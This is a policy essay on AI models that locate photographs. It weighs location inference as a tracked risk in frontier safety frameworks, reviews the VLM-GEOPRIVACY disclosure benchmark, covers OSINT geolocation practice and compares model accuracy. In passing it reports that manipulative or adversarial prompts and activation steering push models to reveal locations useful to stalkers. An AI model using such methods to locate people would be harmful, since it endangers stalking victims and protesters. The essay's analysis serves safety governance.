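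Persuasion is the closest precedent for leaving location inference out. Its harms also come from small effects on a great many people. OpenAI tracked it until 2025, then removed it, saying that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without specifying which criteria. But Google has similar aims and still has a threshold for the same kind of harm, under the name harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's decision doesn't settle how to treat location inference.

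Facility identification could more easily lead to severe harm, because one attack on the right site could hurt thousands of people. But the sites where an attack would do the most damage, such as large dams and nuclear power stations, are mostly on public maps already. A model would add more by identifying unremarkable buildings that a power or telephone network depends on. An attacker might need to hit several of those to cause damage on the scale OpenAI specifies, and would still need weapons and people. Facility identification could meet the severity criterion, but nobody has yet set out a detailed threat model in which it does.

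### Could it have happened in 2021, and can anyone undo it?

A harm is *net new* if it was out of reach without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline. This definition supports including location inference, because Anthropic's argument is about cost and scale. An agency that can profile many times more people than it could in 2021 has gained something new even if it uses no new method. It is harder to call the harm net new when a stalker has one victim in mind, because in 2021 he could already have searched for a matching street himself or asked hobbyists online to do it. Whether models go well beyond what was possible then needs to be tested, and the answer may differ between a famous square and an anonymous cul-de-sac.

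The final criterion is that the severe harm is felt immediately or is impossible to remedy. At the scale of one person, location inference clearly meets it, because nobody can make a stalker forget an address, moving house is expensive, and death is irreversible. Facilities meet it for similar reasons, since an owner can't easily move a factory once an enemy knows what it makes.

The criterion is harder to meet when the harm falls on thousands of separate victims. A pandemic may spread before anyone can stop it, but two thousand stalkings over a year give a developer time to notice the problem, ban accounts and retrain the model. The argument that location inference is severe enough because its harms add up therefore weakens the case for including it under this criterion.

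That defence works only if the developer finds out. A victim may never learn how her stalker found her, and his request to the model may have looked like any other question about a holiday photo. The developer also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government that has identified most of its opponents may be impossible to remove, and the harm would then be irremediable even though it built up slowly. On balance, the criterion seems to count against treating ordinary stalking as a tracked risk, but much less against including state persecution.

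A capability that fails one of OpenAI's criteria could still join the Research Categories, for which OpenAI undertakes to develop threat models, improve measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Facility identification looks like a reasonable candidate, since it mainly lacks a developed threat model and a good test. Google introduced its lower tier in April for significant risks that arise before a model reaches its main thresholds, and says it may extend the tier to other risks as its threat modelling develops.

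### The argument from focus

OpenAI says it sets its bar so high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". None of the three was discussing location inference, but their reasoning applies to it. Expert staff are scarce, and testing for stalking risks would take their time away from work on pandemics.

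Tracking a category takes considerable work. At OpenAI, staff must write a threat model and get a senior safety group to approve it. They must then test a version of each covered model that almost never refuses, and investigate further if the results are worrying. If the model crosses the threshold, they must also show before release that the safeguards are good enough. Under the EU Code, according to METR's comparison, a developer that identifies a systemic risk must also define measurable tiers for it, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

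Events at OpenAI suggest that resources for this work are strained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. According to Constantin's August report, the monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs also adds roughly 20% to their computing costs. OpenAI did not use this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

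That lapse supports the argument less than it may seem to. OpenAI misjudged a model's abilities in an area it already tracked, and there is no sign that work on a lesser risk had distracted its staff. If anything, the episode is a reason to test a wider range of abilities, since a company can't correct a bad estimate of an ability it never tests.

Persuasion is a better example. OpenAI dropped the category, then brought it back as harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework's sections on cyber offence and CBRN weapons set out three tiers of capability, each with examples. The section on manipulation has no such tiers, and OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. A category added before anyone has a good threat model can end up with little content, and this could easily happen to location inference, particularly for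 facilities.

The argument from focus is much weaker against measuring this ability and publishing the results. Running a model on several thousand photographs and calculating how far its guesses are from the true locations is cheap compared with a laboratory study of biological weapons, and people who work on privacy could do it without diverting biologists. Most of the expense comes later, in trials with human volunteers and in building safeguards, which a developer that only publishes results can avoid.

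### Leaving it to other rules

If location inference stays outside the frameworks, the harm has to be addressed another way. OpenAI, for example, handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing before release. The same may be true of using models to find people. A stalker's request to locate a street looks much like a tourist's, but monitoring can pick up an account that submits forty pictures of one woman, which a test of the model's accuracy can't do.

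Anthropic's usage policy already forbids non-consensual surveillance, and the company has banned accounts for it. Every American state also has a law against stalking, and European data protection law treats a person's location as personal data. These laws directly address the harm, and they apply whether the offender used an AI model, a private detective or a paper map.

They have gaps, though. European data protection law doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so it does little to stop a man from searching for his former girlfriend, although the criminal law may. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to fear either. Account bans don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. None of these rules requires a developer to find out what a new model can do. If Anthropic had relied only on its usage policy, it could still have banned the surveillance accounts,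 but it would not have learned how well Kimi K3, which anyone can download, locates photographs.

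## The case for testing what models disclose instead of what they can infer

Most people who ask a chatbot where a photo was taken use the product as its developer released it, with its training and filters in place. Disclosure tests are meant to reflect what these people see. The tests need a standard for how much detail is too much, and the main research in this area bases its standard on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy.

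### Privacy as appropriate flow

The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why people object to surveillance in public places, where anyone could have seen them. She argued that privacy depends on whether personal information is shared according to the norms of the setting, not on whether it stays secret. A patient can describe her symptoms to her doctor without any loss of privacy, but the doctor would wrong her by describing them to her employer.

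In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing just one of these can break a norm. Her examples include a political rally, where it matters whether a fellow protester notices you or a police camera records you.

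The theory explains why naming the place in a photo can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. A tourist who poses in front of the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower is showing people where she is, so a model that names the place reveals only what she meant everyone to know. Someone may post a photo of a protest to show the placards. If a model names the square, anyone who recognises a face in the crowd, possibly including the police, can then place that person at the protest.

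Nissenbaum argues that the norms for an inferred fact don't simply carry over from the facts behind it. Her example is the American retailer Target, which worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought without accepting that it knows they are pregnant. By the same logic, whoever posted the protest photo didn't make the location public just because the clues are in the picture. A home address that a model infers from brickwork and a street lamp should likewise be treated as a home address.

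Some evidence suggests that the public agrees. In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people to judge scenarios in which someone collects location data. Respondents expected privacy even in public places, and were much more sensitive to tracking that revealed a meaningful place, such as home or work, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates. The scenarios concerned location tracking rather than photographs, but the result suggests that an error in kilometres is a poor measure of what people mind, since a guess that is 300 metres out may still name the right clinic.

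### How VLM-GEOPRIVACY works

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a test called VLM-GEOPRIVACY in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They point out that most earlier benchmarks measured only how well models locate photos. They don't discuss developers' safety frameworks, so the idea that a disclosure test could replace a capability test in those frameworks goes beyond their paper.

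The researchers started with more than 100,000 photos from public datasets, originally posted on Flickr and Shutterstock. They used a small AI model to pick out pictures with people, private spaces, sensitive events or identifying details. They checked the results by hand and favoured harder cases, such as a little-known landmark or a small street sign in the background. This left 1,200 photos. About 61% mainly show people who happened to be in the picture, and about 11% show politically or culturally sensitive events. Only 2.5%, or around 30 photos, fall under private spaces such as homes and gardens, so the test provides little evidence about cases where a stalker wants an address.

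Annotators answered six questions about each photo: how recognisable the place is, whether the photographer seems to have wanted to show it, whether the photo is really about some activity, whether faces are visible, whether the people are with the photographer, and whether the photographer probably overlooked clues to the location. A seventh question asked how much an AI model should reveal. There were three levels:

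- abstain, or name nothing more specific than a continent;
- name the country or city;
- give the exact location.

The annotators' written rules favoured abstention for photos of homes, religious gatherings, sensitive political events and children. Two annotators separately labelled 200 photos, and their agreement on the right level was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

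The split between the levels affects how to interpret the results. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, which reuses the benchmark, reports that of the 1,198 photos still available, 485 are labelled for abstention, 240 for country or city, and 473 for the exact location. A model that always gave an exact location would match the annotators on 39% of photos and reveal too much on the other 61%. A model that never answered would match them on 40%.

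### How the models did

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-weight models. In the basic condition, the models chose the level of detail themselves. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the annotators on 49.7% of photos, only about nine points more than a model would score by never answering. DeepSeek-VL2 did worst, at 29.1%.

The researchers published over-disclosure rates for nine of the models. The table shows five of them, with the two fixed strategies for comparison.

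| | Matched annotators | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Revealed something when it should have abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| *Always exact* | 39% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
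| *Never answers* | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The models have similar scores for agreement with people (first column), but they make opposite mistakes. GPT-5 behaved a lot like a model that always gives an exact location, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer to one that never answers. A developer that looked only at the agreement scores would miss this difference.

The models adjusted their answers to what the picture showed, but not enough. When a face was visible, all five OpenAI models that were examined more closely abstained less often than the annotators wanted. When no face was visible, they more often revealed too little than too much. Ordinary follow-up questions increased over-disclosure in all nine models, and adversarial prompts made most of them reveal more.

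Part of the problem seems to be how models behave rather than what they understand. When GPT-5 was given the seven questions and the annotators' rules and only had to pick an option, it chose the right level 64.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% when it answered freely. *Steering Vision-Language Models* found a similar gap in four small open-weight models. A simple statistical readout of a model's internal state, taken just before it answered, gave the right level for 54% to 59% of photos, while the models' answers were right for only 28% to 47%. A test of whether a model knows the norms would therefore have missed much of the problem.

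All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the results are better evidence of what a disclosure test can detect than of how current products behave.

### Is it better to refuse everything?

A developer could avoid over-disclosure by training its models never to locate photos. Yang and colleagues argue against this because it would treat the tourist in Las Vegas the same way as the protester. Earlier researchers had proposed letting an administrator set one maximum level of detail for every picture. Yang and colleagues think that could suit an organisation with clear rules, but not a public chatbot that receives every kind of photo. They want the model to judge each picture individually. They also count needless refusals as errors, so that a model can't score well just by refusing.

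Nissenbaum's theory supports testing what models disclose. She objects that people who talk about trading privacy for usefulness assume that privacy means stopping the flow of information. If naming a landmark is appropriate, it doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, so refusing to name it protects nobody.

The benchmark's results support the argument less well once revealing too much is counted as worse than revealing too little. A tourist who gets no answer can look the place up, but a woman whose street a model has revealed may have to move. Suppose that revealing too much is *w* times as bad as revealing too little. The total harm from Claude Sonnet 4's errors is then 11.5*w* + 39.2 per hundred photos, compared with about 59.5 for never answering. Never answering is therefore better than using Claude Sonnet 4 once *w* is greater than about 1.8, and better than using GPT-5 once *w* is greater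 than only 1.1. If *w* is 2, never answering is better than using any of the nine models, at least on these photos.

Still, the researchers chose these photos because they contained something sensitive. Users' photos in general probably include more landmarks and empty beaches, and blanket refusal would do worse on those. The models could also improve. So the study makes a good case for context-sensitive disclosure as a goal, but it doesn't show that the models of the time did it well enough to be better than blanket refusal.

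### What the picture leaves out

Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends partly on who receives the information, which a photo doesn't show. The protest picture might come from a police officer, from a reporter checking whether the protest happened, or from someone who was there and has forgotten the name of the square. VLM-GEOPRIVACY gives all three the same label because it varies only the content of the image. It describes the recipient only as the person asking, who might be malicious.

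In *Position*, published a year before the benchmark, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine studies that had applied contextual integrity to language models. They criticised studies that left out some of the five features or treated legal rules as social norms. They noted that taking a stranger's photo on a train may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. VLM-GEOPRIVACY is open to both criticisms because it holds the recipient fixed and its rules for abstention draw on European data protection law and an American law on children's privacy.

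Yang and colleagues can reasonably reply that in practice the model usually sees only an image and a question, can't ask the person who posted the photo, and can't rely on the user to explain honestly what he wants. A guess based on the picture may be the best anyone can do. But some of the labels will then be wrong for some users, however well a model learns them. The labels also record the judgement of annotators who followed the researchers' rules. Yang and colleagues say they aimed at average expectations, and leave cultural differences to later work.

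Scoring one photo at a time also misses what a model discloses across several photos. A model could appropriately name only the city where each of a woman's photos was taken and pass every time, even though its answers together would show where she had traveled. For collections of images, the test would have to score the whole conversation.

Contextual integrity offers little help with facilities, because it is about personal information and an electricity substation has no privacy. A developer could still test whether its product will disclose what an unlabelled building is for, but it would need another basis, probably security, for deciding which answers reveal too much.

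### People who mean harm

A disclosure test measures what a released product discloses under the test's conditions, which a determined user can change. He can say that the photo is from his own holiday, and the model has no way to check. *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that such prompts could get chatbots to give help useful to stalkers. If one product keeps refusing, the user can try another.

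Someone using an open-weight model may not need to persuade it to reveal a location. *Steering Vision-Language Models* describes a way to make a model give more or less location detail by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. The researchers wanted answers that suited the picture, but whoever runs the model chooses the setting. A good disclosure score for an open-weight model therefore applies only to people who run it unaltered.

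A low disclosure score also doesn't mean that a model lacks the ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose unsafe actions, found that this tendency was largely unrelated to their general capability. A developer worried about a government hunting for its opponents needs to know what the model could do for someone who has got past its refusals, and a disclosure test can't measure that.

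The best reply is that most harm may not come from such people. Yang and colleagues designed their test conditions around three kinds of user: an ordinary person with no bad intent, an expert with no bad intent, and a malicious expert. They left out the malicious person with no expertise. A jealous ex-boyfriend, for example, may type the same question as a tourist, so the result for plain questions applies to him. Given those questions, GPT-5 revealed something about most of the photos it should have kept quiet about. A refusal that an expert could get around in minutes might still stop someone who is briefly angry and gives up after one try.

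This is plausible for impulsive harassment but less convincing for a stalker willing to spend weeks on one woman. Nobody has published figures on how much of the harm each causes. Developers are in the best position to find out, since they can see how many location requests are single questions and how many come from accounts that keep trying. Even if casual users cause most of the incidents, a few determined ones could cause most of the worst harm, which is the kind safety frameworks mainly address.

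### What a developer would learn from both tests

Some developers already combine the two approaches for other risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that first runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what its models can do, then evaluates its safeguards separately. The review criticizes the company for not explaining how it runs the safeguards evaluation or what counts as passing.

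A developer could use the same photos in both tests, giving them first to a version of the model that almost never refuses and then to the product it plans to release. Suppose there are two models and 1,000 photos for which people think a model should abstain.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Photos it can place within 1 km when it doesn't refuse | 300 | 40 |
| Photos for which the released product gives that location | 30 | 30 |
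| Share of its correct locations that the product withholds | 90% | 25% |

The models look equally safe on the disclosure test alone, while C looks far more dangerous on the capability test alone. Together, the results show that C's safeguards work well but must withhold many locations that C can infer, so its developer should put effort into checking how easily they fail. D has almost no safeguards and reveals few locations mainly because it can infer few. If D's developer made it as capable as C and changed nothing else, it could reveal about 225 of the 1,000 locations instead of 30.

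Something like this may have happened in the real results. GPT-4.1-mini revealed too much on 29.5% of photos, while the larger GPT-4.1 did so on 44.0%. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because smaller models are less sure where a photo was taken and so abstain more often. If they are right, the smaller model's lower rate doesn't show better judgment about what to disclose, and the gap would shrink as small models improved.

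Running both tests would also separate real leaks from wrong guesses. VLM-GEOPRIVACY scores how specific an answer is, whether or not it is correct, so a model that confidently names the wrong street counts as revealing too much. The wrong answer can still hurt whoever lives there, but the remedy is different. A model that gives away correct addresses needs to withhold them, while one that invents addresses needs to say that it can't identify the location. For a similar reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, reports how harmful a model's answers are alongside how often the model refuses. The same harmfulness score could come from a model that almost never complies or one that almost always does.

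The extra work would be modest. Anthropic's photo test uses images from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, and 1,100 of the 1,200 photos in VLM-GEOPRIVACY come from subsets of the same collection. Those 1,100 photos already have labels for how much a model should reveal, and the labelling is the laborious part.

For an open-weight model, the capability result matters more, and the developer needs it before release, while it can still hold the model back.

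## How investigators locate images, and why they want the capability available

Journalists and human rights investigators were working out where photographs were taken long before AI models could do it. They call this work open-source investigation, or OSINT, because it relies only on material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, maps and satellite images. The investigative group Bellingcat teaches it in a twelve-hour online course, *Introduction to Geolocation, Satellite Imagery Techniques & Chronolocation* (2026), with examples including airstrikes, natural disasters and oil spills. Some of these investigators now use AI models, and they could lose a useful tool if developers respond to the risk of stalking or targeting by making their models refuse to locate images.

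### Finding a cliff in Tigray

Investigators usually begin with clues to the region, such as the language on a sign, the style of the buildings or the plants. They then search maps and satellite images for places that fit, and compare features that don't move. Sometimes the roads are enough. *Building expertise through UGC verification*, a handbook chapter for journalists, describes a video of rebel fighters walking through the Libyan town of Brega. The video seemed to show no large landmark such as a mosque, so the investigator sketched the streets the fighters walked along and found the same pattern in a satellite image.

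In a harder case, five videos posted online in March 2021 showed soldiers detaining and killing unarmed men, apparently in the Tigray region of Ethiopia. Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) explains how its investigators, working with CNN, identified the location. They first narrowed the search to an area near the small town of Mahibere Dego, which is full of escarpments like the one in the videos.

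Shadows narrowed the search further. They were much longer than the people casting them, so the sun must have been less than 45 degrees above the horizon, which meant early morning or late afternoon. In the later clips the shadows had disappeared and dusk was falling, so it was late afternoon. The investigators could therefore infer that the shadows pointed roughly north-east, away from the setting sun. Knowing this direction, they could rule out many parts of the plateau.

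They then studied every escarpment that still fitted and found a likely spot, with a gully like the one in the footage. But the mountains in the background didn't quite match. The elevation data in Google Earth seemed to miss any detail smaller than about 65 to 85 metres, so either the data or the location could have been wrong. Amnesty built a 3D model of the terrain, laid a sharper satellite image over it and worked out where the camera must have been. The gully, a curved path, individual bushes and the skyline then lined up well enough to confirm the location. Amnesty was less sure where the fifth video was filmed, and says investigators need to communicate such doubt clearly.

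A separate team from BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and Newsy analysed the same footage with different elevation data and chose a location about 250 metres away. That was close enough to establish that the killings happened near Mahibere Dego, but it would not be precise enough to reliably identify a house for a raid. Amnesty would not publish until it also had testimony from victims' families or eyewitnesses.

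### Professional standards

The main professional guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley. It divides verification into three checks: who a file came from, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its content is true. Geolocation is part of the third check, as is "chronolocation", or working out when an image was made. An investigator who has located a video still has to finish the third check and do the other two.

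The protocol also tells investigators to test several hypotheses instead of favouring one, and recommends peer review. In their reports, investigators should acknowledge gaps and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They may use automated tools, but either the user or the developer has to be able to explain the tools in court. This is difficult with an AI model because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

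The protocol also has rules to protect people. It warns that public information can still have private implications, and that pieces which reveal little separately can identify someone when combined. It says investigators should collect only what they need, take special care when identifying a person from physical features, and consider leaving out details that could endanger sources, witnesses or victims. Precise geolocation can create this danger by itself. If someone films soldiers from a bedroom window, working out the camera's position also locates the bedroom. Publishing only the name of the town may be enough to prove what happened without exposing the person who filmed it.

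These standards show that careful investigators have considered the harms that worry privacy campaigners. But anyone can ignore the standards, and a militia can use the same method to find the bedroom.

### Which steps models speed up

Models help most with reading clues and narrowing the region. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports that in Bellingcat's latest tests, the best models could do this faster than a person under some conditions, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

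Narrowing the region can save a lot of time. If a model gets within 25 km of the right place, the investigator has about 2,000 square kilometres left to search, or roughly 1/75,000 of the world's land. On terrain like the plateau around Mahibere Dego, though, an area that size could still contain many similar cliffs.

Models also increasingly help with the next step, searching maps and satellite images. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) recall in *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) that they used to compare pictures with satellite maps by eye. They have now tested six models and tools for the job. Bellingcat is building its own tools for AI agents and says early tests are promising. Its staff don't seem to think this makes investigators unnecessary. Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric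 whisk", and added that the cook still has to check the result.

A person still has to make the final match and do any work that depends on facts nobody has put online. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a 19-month search for the Ukrainian military camp shown in one video. Many camps were missing from the available satellite images or still under construction in them, so Bellingcat asked a Ukrainian television producer to check with military sources. A better model might have compared the images faster, but it could not have found a camp that the images didn't show.

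People also have to decide whether the footage is real. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions*, by staff at the human rights group WITNESS, describes testing chatbots with fake images. ChatGPT suggested two possible border crossings for a video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, but did not flag that the whole scene was AI-generated. In another test, the staff took a photo of a burnt-out shopping centre in Iraq, used AI to restore the building and added a false date from after the fire. Gemini treated the shadows and street activity as confirmation of the false time. It mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that.

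Newer models may catch these particular fakes, but geolocation has a more basic limit. A forger can add an explosion to footage of a real street, and the better the forgery, the more accurately an investigator or a model will match it to that street. The correct location can then make the false footage look more credible.

Independent checking could become harder as more people use the same models. The two teams in the Tigray case used different elevation data, so their close agreement was good evidence. If both had asked the same model first and then looked for features that supported its answer, they could have agreed because they had made the same mistake. To keep the checks independent, one investigator could work without seeing the model's suggestion.

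### When a plausible answer is wrong

A plausible wrong answer can do more damage than an absurd one, which an investigator will reject, because it may survive the first check. In Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, from August 2025, many of the older models mistook a beach with a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk for Scheveningen. A hurried reporter might well have accepted that answer, because Scheveningen is also a Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. But its wheel stands on a pier, while the one in the photo rose behind sand dunes.

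The user can also lead the model to a wrong answer. When WITNESS staff asked Gemini a neutral question about a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, it identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires, it agreed and supplied details to match. This is particularly dangerous in verification, because investigators often start from someone else's claim about the picture.

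Even a low error rate would harm an organisation such as Bellingcat, whose reputation depends on accuracy, because a government could use a single wrong location to discredit a whole report. Suppose a report on an air campaign relies on 50 videos, and each location has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one is wrong.

In war, the same kind of mistake can kill people. Postma and Ramalho point to the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The review found that flawed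 intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, which killed at least 123 children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the underlying problem as the military's failure to update its record of a site that had changed.

The mistake at Minab was about what was on the site. Nobody seems to have placed a photograph in the wrong location, so a model with perfect photo geolocation would not have prevented it. But it shows how an old record can make a wrong answer look plausible, and how much harm can follow if nobody checks the answer against newer evidence. Reporters can publish a correction, but a military that relies on a model's answer may have no chance to correct a mistake. It therefore needs more human checking than a newsroom does, even though the model's appeal is that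 it saves analysts' time.

### The accountability argument

Investigators have good reason to want this capability, because governments often deny atrocities and the location of a video is hard to dispute. In 2018, a video appeared that showed Cameroonian soldiers leading away two women and two young children and shooting them. The government at first called it "fake news", according to BBC's *Cameroon*. The BBC's team located the scene by matching the mountain ridge in the background, then a kink in a path and the buildings beside it, as Benjamin Strick, one of the investigators, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

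Buildings also helped the team date the killings. Columbia Journalism Review's *a master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* explains that one building had walls in the video that were still missing in November 2014, while satellite images showed that another building in the video was demolished after February 2016. The shootings therefore happened between those dates, and shadows helped narrow the range.

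The Minab strike shows why outsiders need to be able to do this work quickly. By Erfan's account, President Trump publicly blamed Iran well before the American investigation was finished. Hindustan Times' *Investigation* includes other evidence that was already public: geolocation images from Bellingcat, a satellite image on which Reuters marked the damage, and a video still that experts told Reuters appeared to show an American Tomahawk missile striking near the school. In September, the Pentagon had still not released its review. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) used the available evidence to assess whether the strike had broken the laws of war.

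The same skill helps people identify false footage, such as a video of one city presented as another. It can also help after disasters, when relief workers need to know which places a report or picture describes. Existing tools for finding locations in written reports are more accurate for Western and wealthier countries, and *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) tests whether language models could narrow that gap. The paper doesn't cover photographs, so it is weaker evidence for keeping image skills available than the war-crimes cases, but it suggests that people in poorer and non-Western countries might benefit most if the models worked well everywhere.

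If developers made their models refuse to locate images, investigators could lose more than the governments they investigate, because a rich state has its own satellites, analysts and software. Restrictions on public data can already have this effect. In October, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) reported that free images from two European satellite systems appeared to be arriving 24 hours late for those areas. Even a delay this short can slow down outside researchers without affecting governments that have their own satellites.

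The contrast isn't complete, because state surveillance operations that rely on Claude, like those Axios reported, would also lose something if commercial models refused to help them. Investigators could turn to open-weight models, which Bellingcat has started to test. Running such a model themselves would also address the WITNESS staff's concern that a company may store sensitive footage its users upload.

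Still, investigators who rely on commercial models depend on decisions they don't control. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew o4-mini-high, which had done best in Bellingcat's first test. Bellingcat called this unfortunate for open-source researchers, because the replacement was worse at locating photos. OpenAI had only changed its product line, whereas a deliberate restriction could remove more of this capability and might apply to every model the company sells.

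### Testing doesn't take the tool away

Developers can test for the capability and publish the results without taking anything away from the investigators who want it available. Bellingcat has run its own tests since June 2025 and publishes the results, which help investigators choose a model and know when to distrust it. Published results could also help a stalker choose a model, but Bellingcat's rankings are already public.

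An investigator might reply that companies usually end up acting on the dangers they measure. That is a reasonable worry about a capability threshold, but it concerns which safeguards to choose. A developer could ban accounts used to hunt for one person, or give vetted users fuller access, without making the model refuse everyone.

Disclosure tests may hinder investigators more than capability tests do, because they can reward models for refusing to locate images. The rules behind VLM-GEOPRIVACY favour withholding the locations of sensitive political events, which human rights investigators spend much of their time studying. A model trained to score well on that test would probably refuse to help locate footage like the Tigray videos. Bellingcat has already met a mild version of this problem. The commercial tool GeoSeer declined to locate four of its 52 test photos on the grounds that they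 were unsuitable.

Capability tests would be more useful to investigators if developers broke down the results by region. The WITNESS staff warn that models are less reliable in the Global South, where less public training data exists. A low median error worldwide could hide large errors in rural Ethiopia, and an investigator with a video from Tigray would need to know about them before trusting the model's answer.

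## How accurately models locate ordinary photographs

IM2GPS, a system from 2008, was the first modern attempt to locate photographs taken anywhere on Earth. It searched a database of photographs with known locations for those that looked most like the one being located. It would have needed an impossibly large database to work well everywhere, so many researchers turned to smaller problems, such as locating pictures within one city or mountain range.

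Google's PlaNet brought deep learning to the problem in 2016. It divided the world into cells and learned to predict which cell a picture came from, because models of the time were bad at predicting coordinates directly. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford system that refined this approach. The researchers trained it on 400,000 images from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and guess its location on a map. PIGEON won all six of its matches against one of the world's best players. On 5,000 places it had not trained on, its median error was 44 km, and only 5.4% of its guesses were within 1 km. The researchers kept the trained model private because of the risk of misuse. They also noted that the US military had funded some of the leading work in the field.

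Systems from a ten-year span can be roughly compared on YFCC4k, a set of about 4,500 Flickr photos. PlaNet placed 5.6% of them within 1 km, and a sister system to PIGEON, trained on Flickr pictures, placed 10.4%. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 17.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 24.3% for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. Both are general-purpose models, and the researchers gave them no extra training for the task.

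### Six thousand Flickr photographs

Anthropic also used Flickr pictures for the test it published in September 2026. It chose 6,000 with precise coordinates, balanced them across continents, and removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models saw only the image. The last three rows of the table show GeoGuessr players' results, which Anthropic used for comparison.

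| | Median distance error | Rate within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| *GeoGuessr Champion Division* | 151 km | – |
| *GeoGuessr Master Division* | 174 km | – |
| *GeoGuessr Gold Division* | 1,714 km | – |

Mythos Preview, the best model, has a median error less than a tenth of Kimi K3's, but it places only about 1.4 times as many photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. Its advantage is therefore mostly in finding the right region. Someone who needs the right street gains much less by using it instead of Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

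Anthropic attributes Mythos's improvement over Opus to better vision and more knowledge of the world. It has since released newer Mythos models, so these figures may understate the accuracy of its current models.

### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic concluded from these results that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results for its own photographs, so it used figures that Haas and colleagues had collected from 458 GeoGuessr duels. Both Mythos models had lower median errors than players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%.

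The players had a clear advantage because they could look around and move along the road, while the models saw a single still image. But they also played under time pressure, because once one player guesses, the other may have only 15 seconds left. The rounds also get harder as a duel goes on. PIGEON had a larger error in the duels than in its ordinary test, which Haas and colleagues attribute to the harder rounds.

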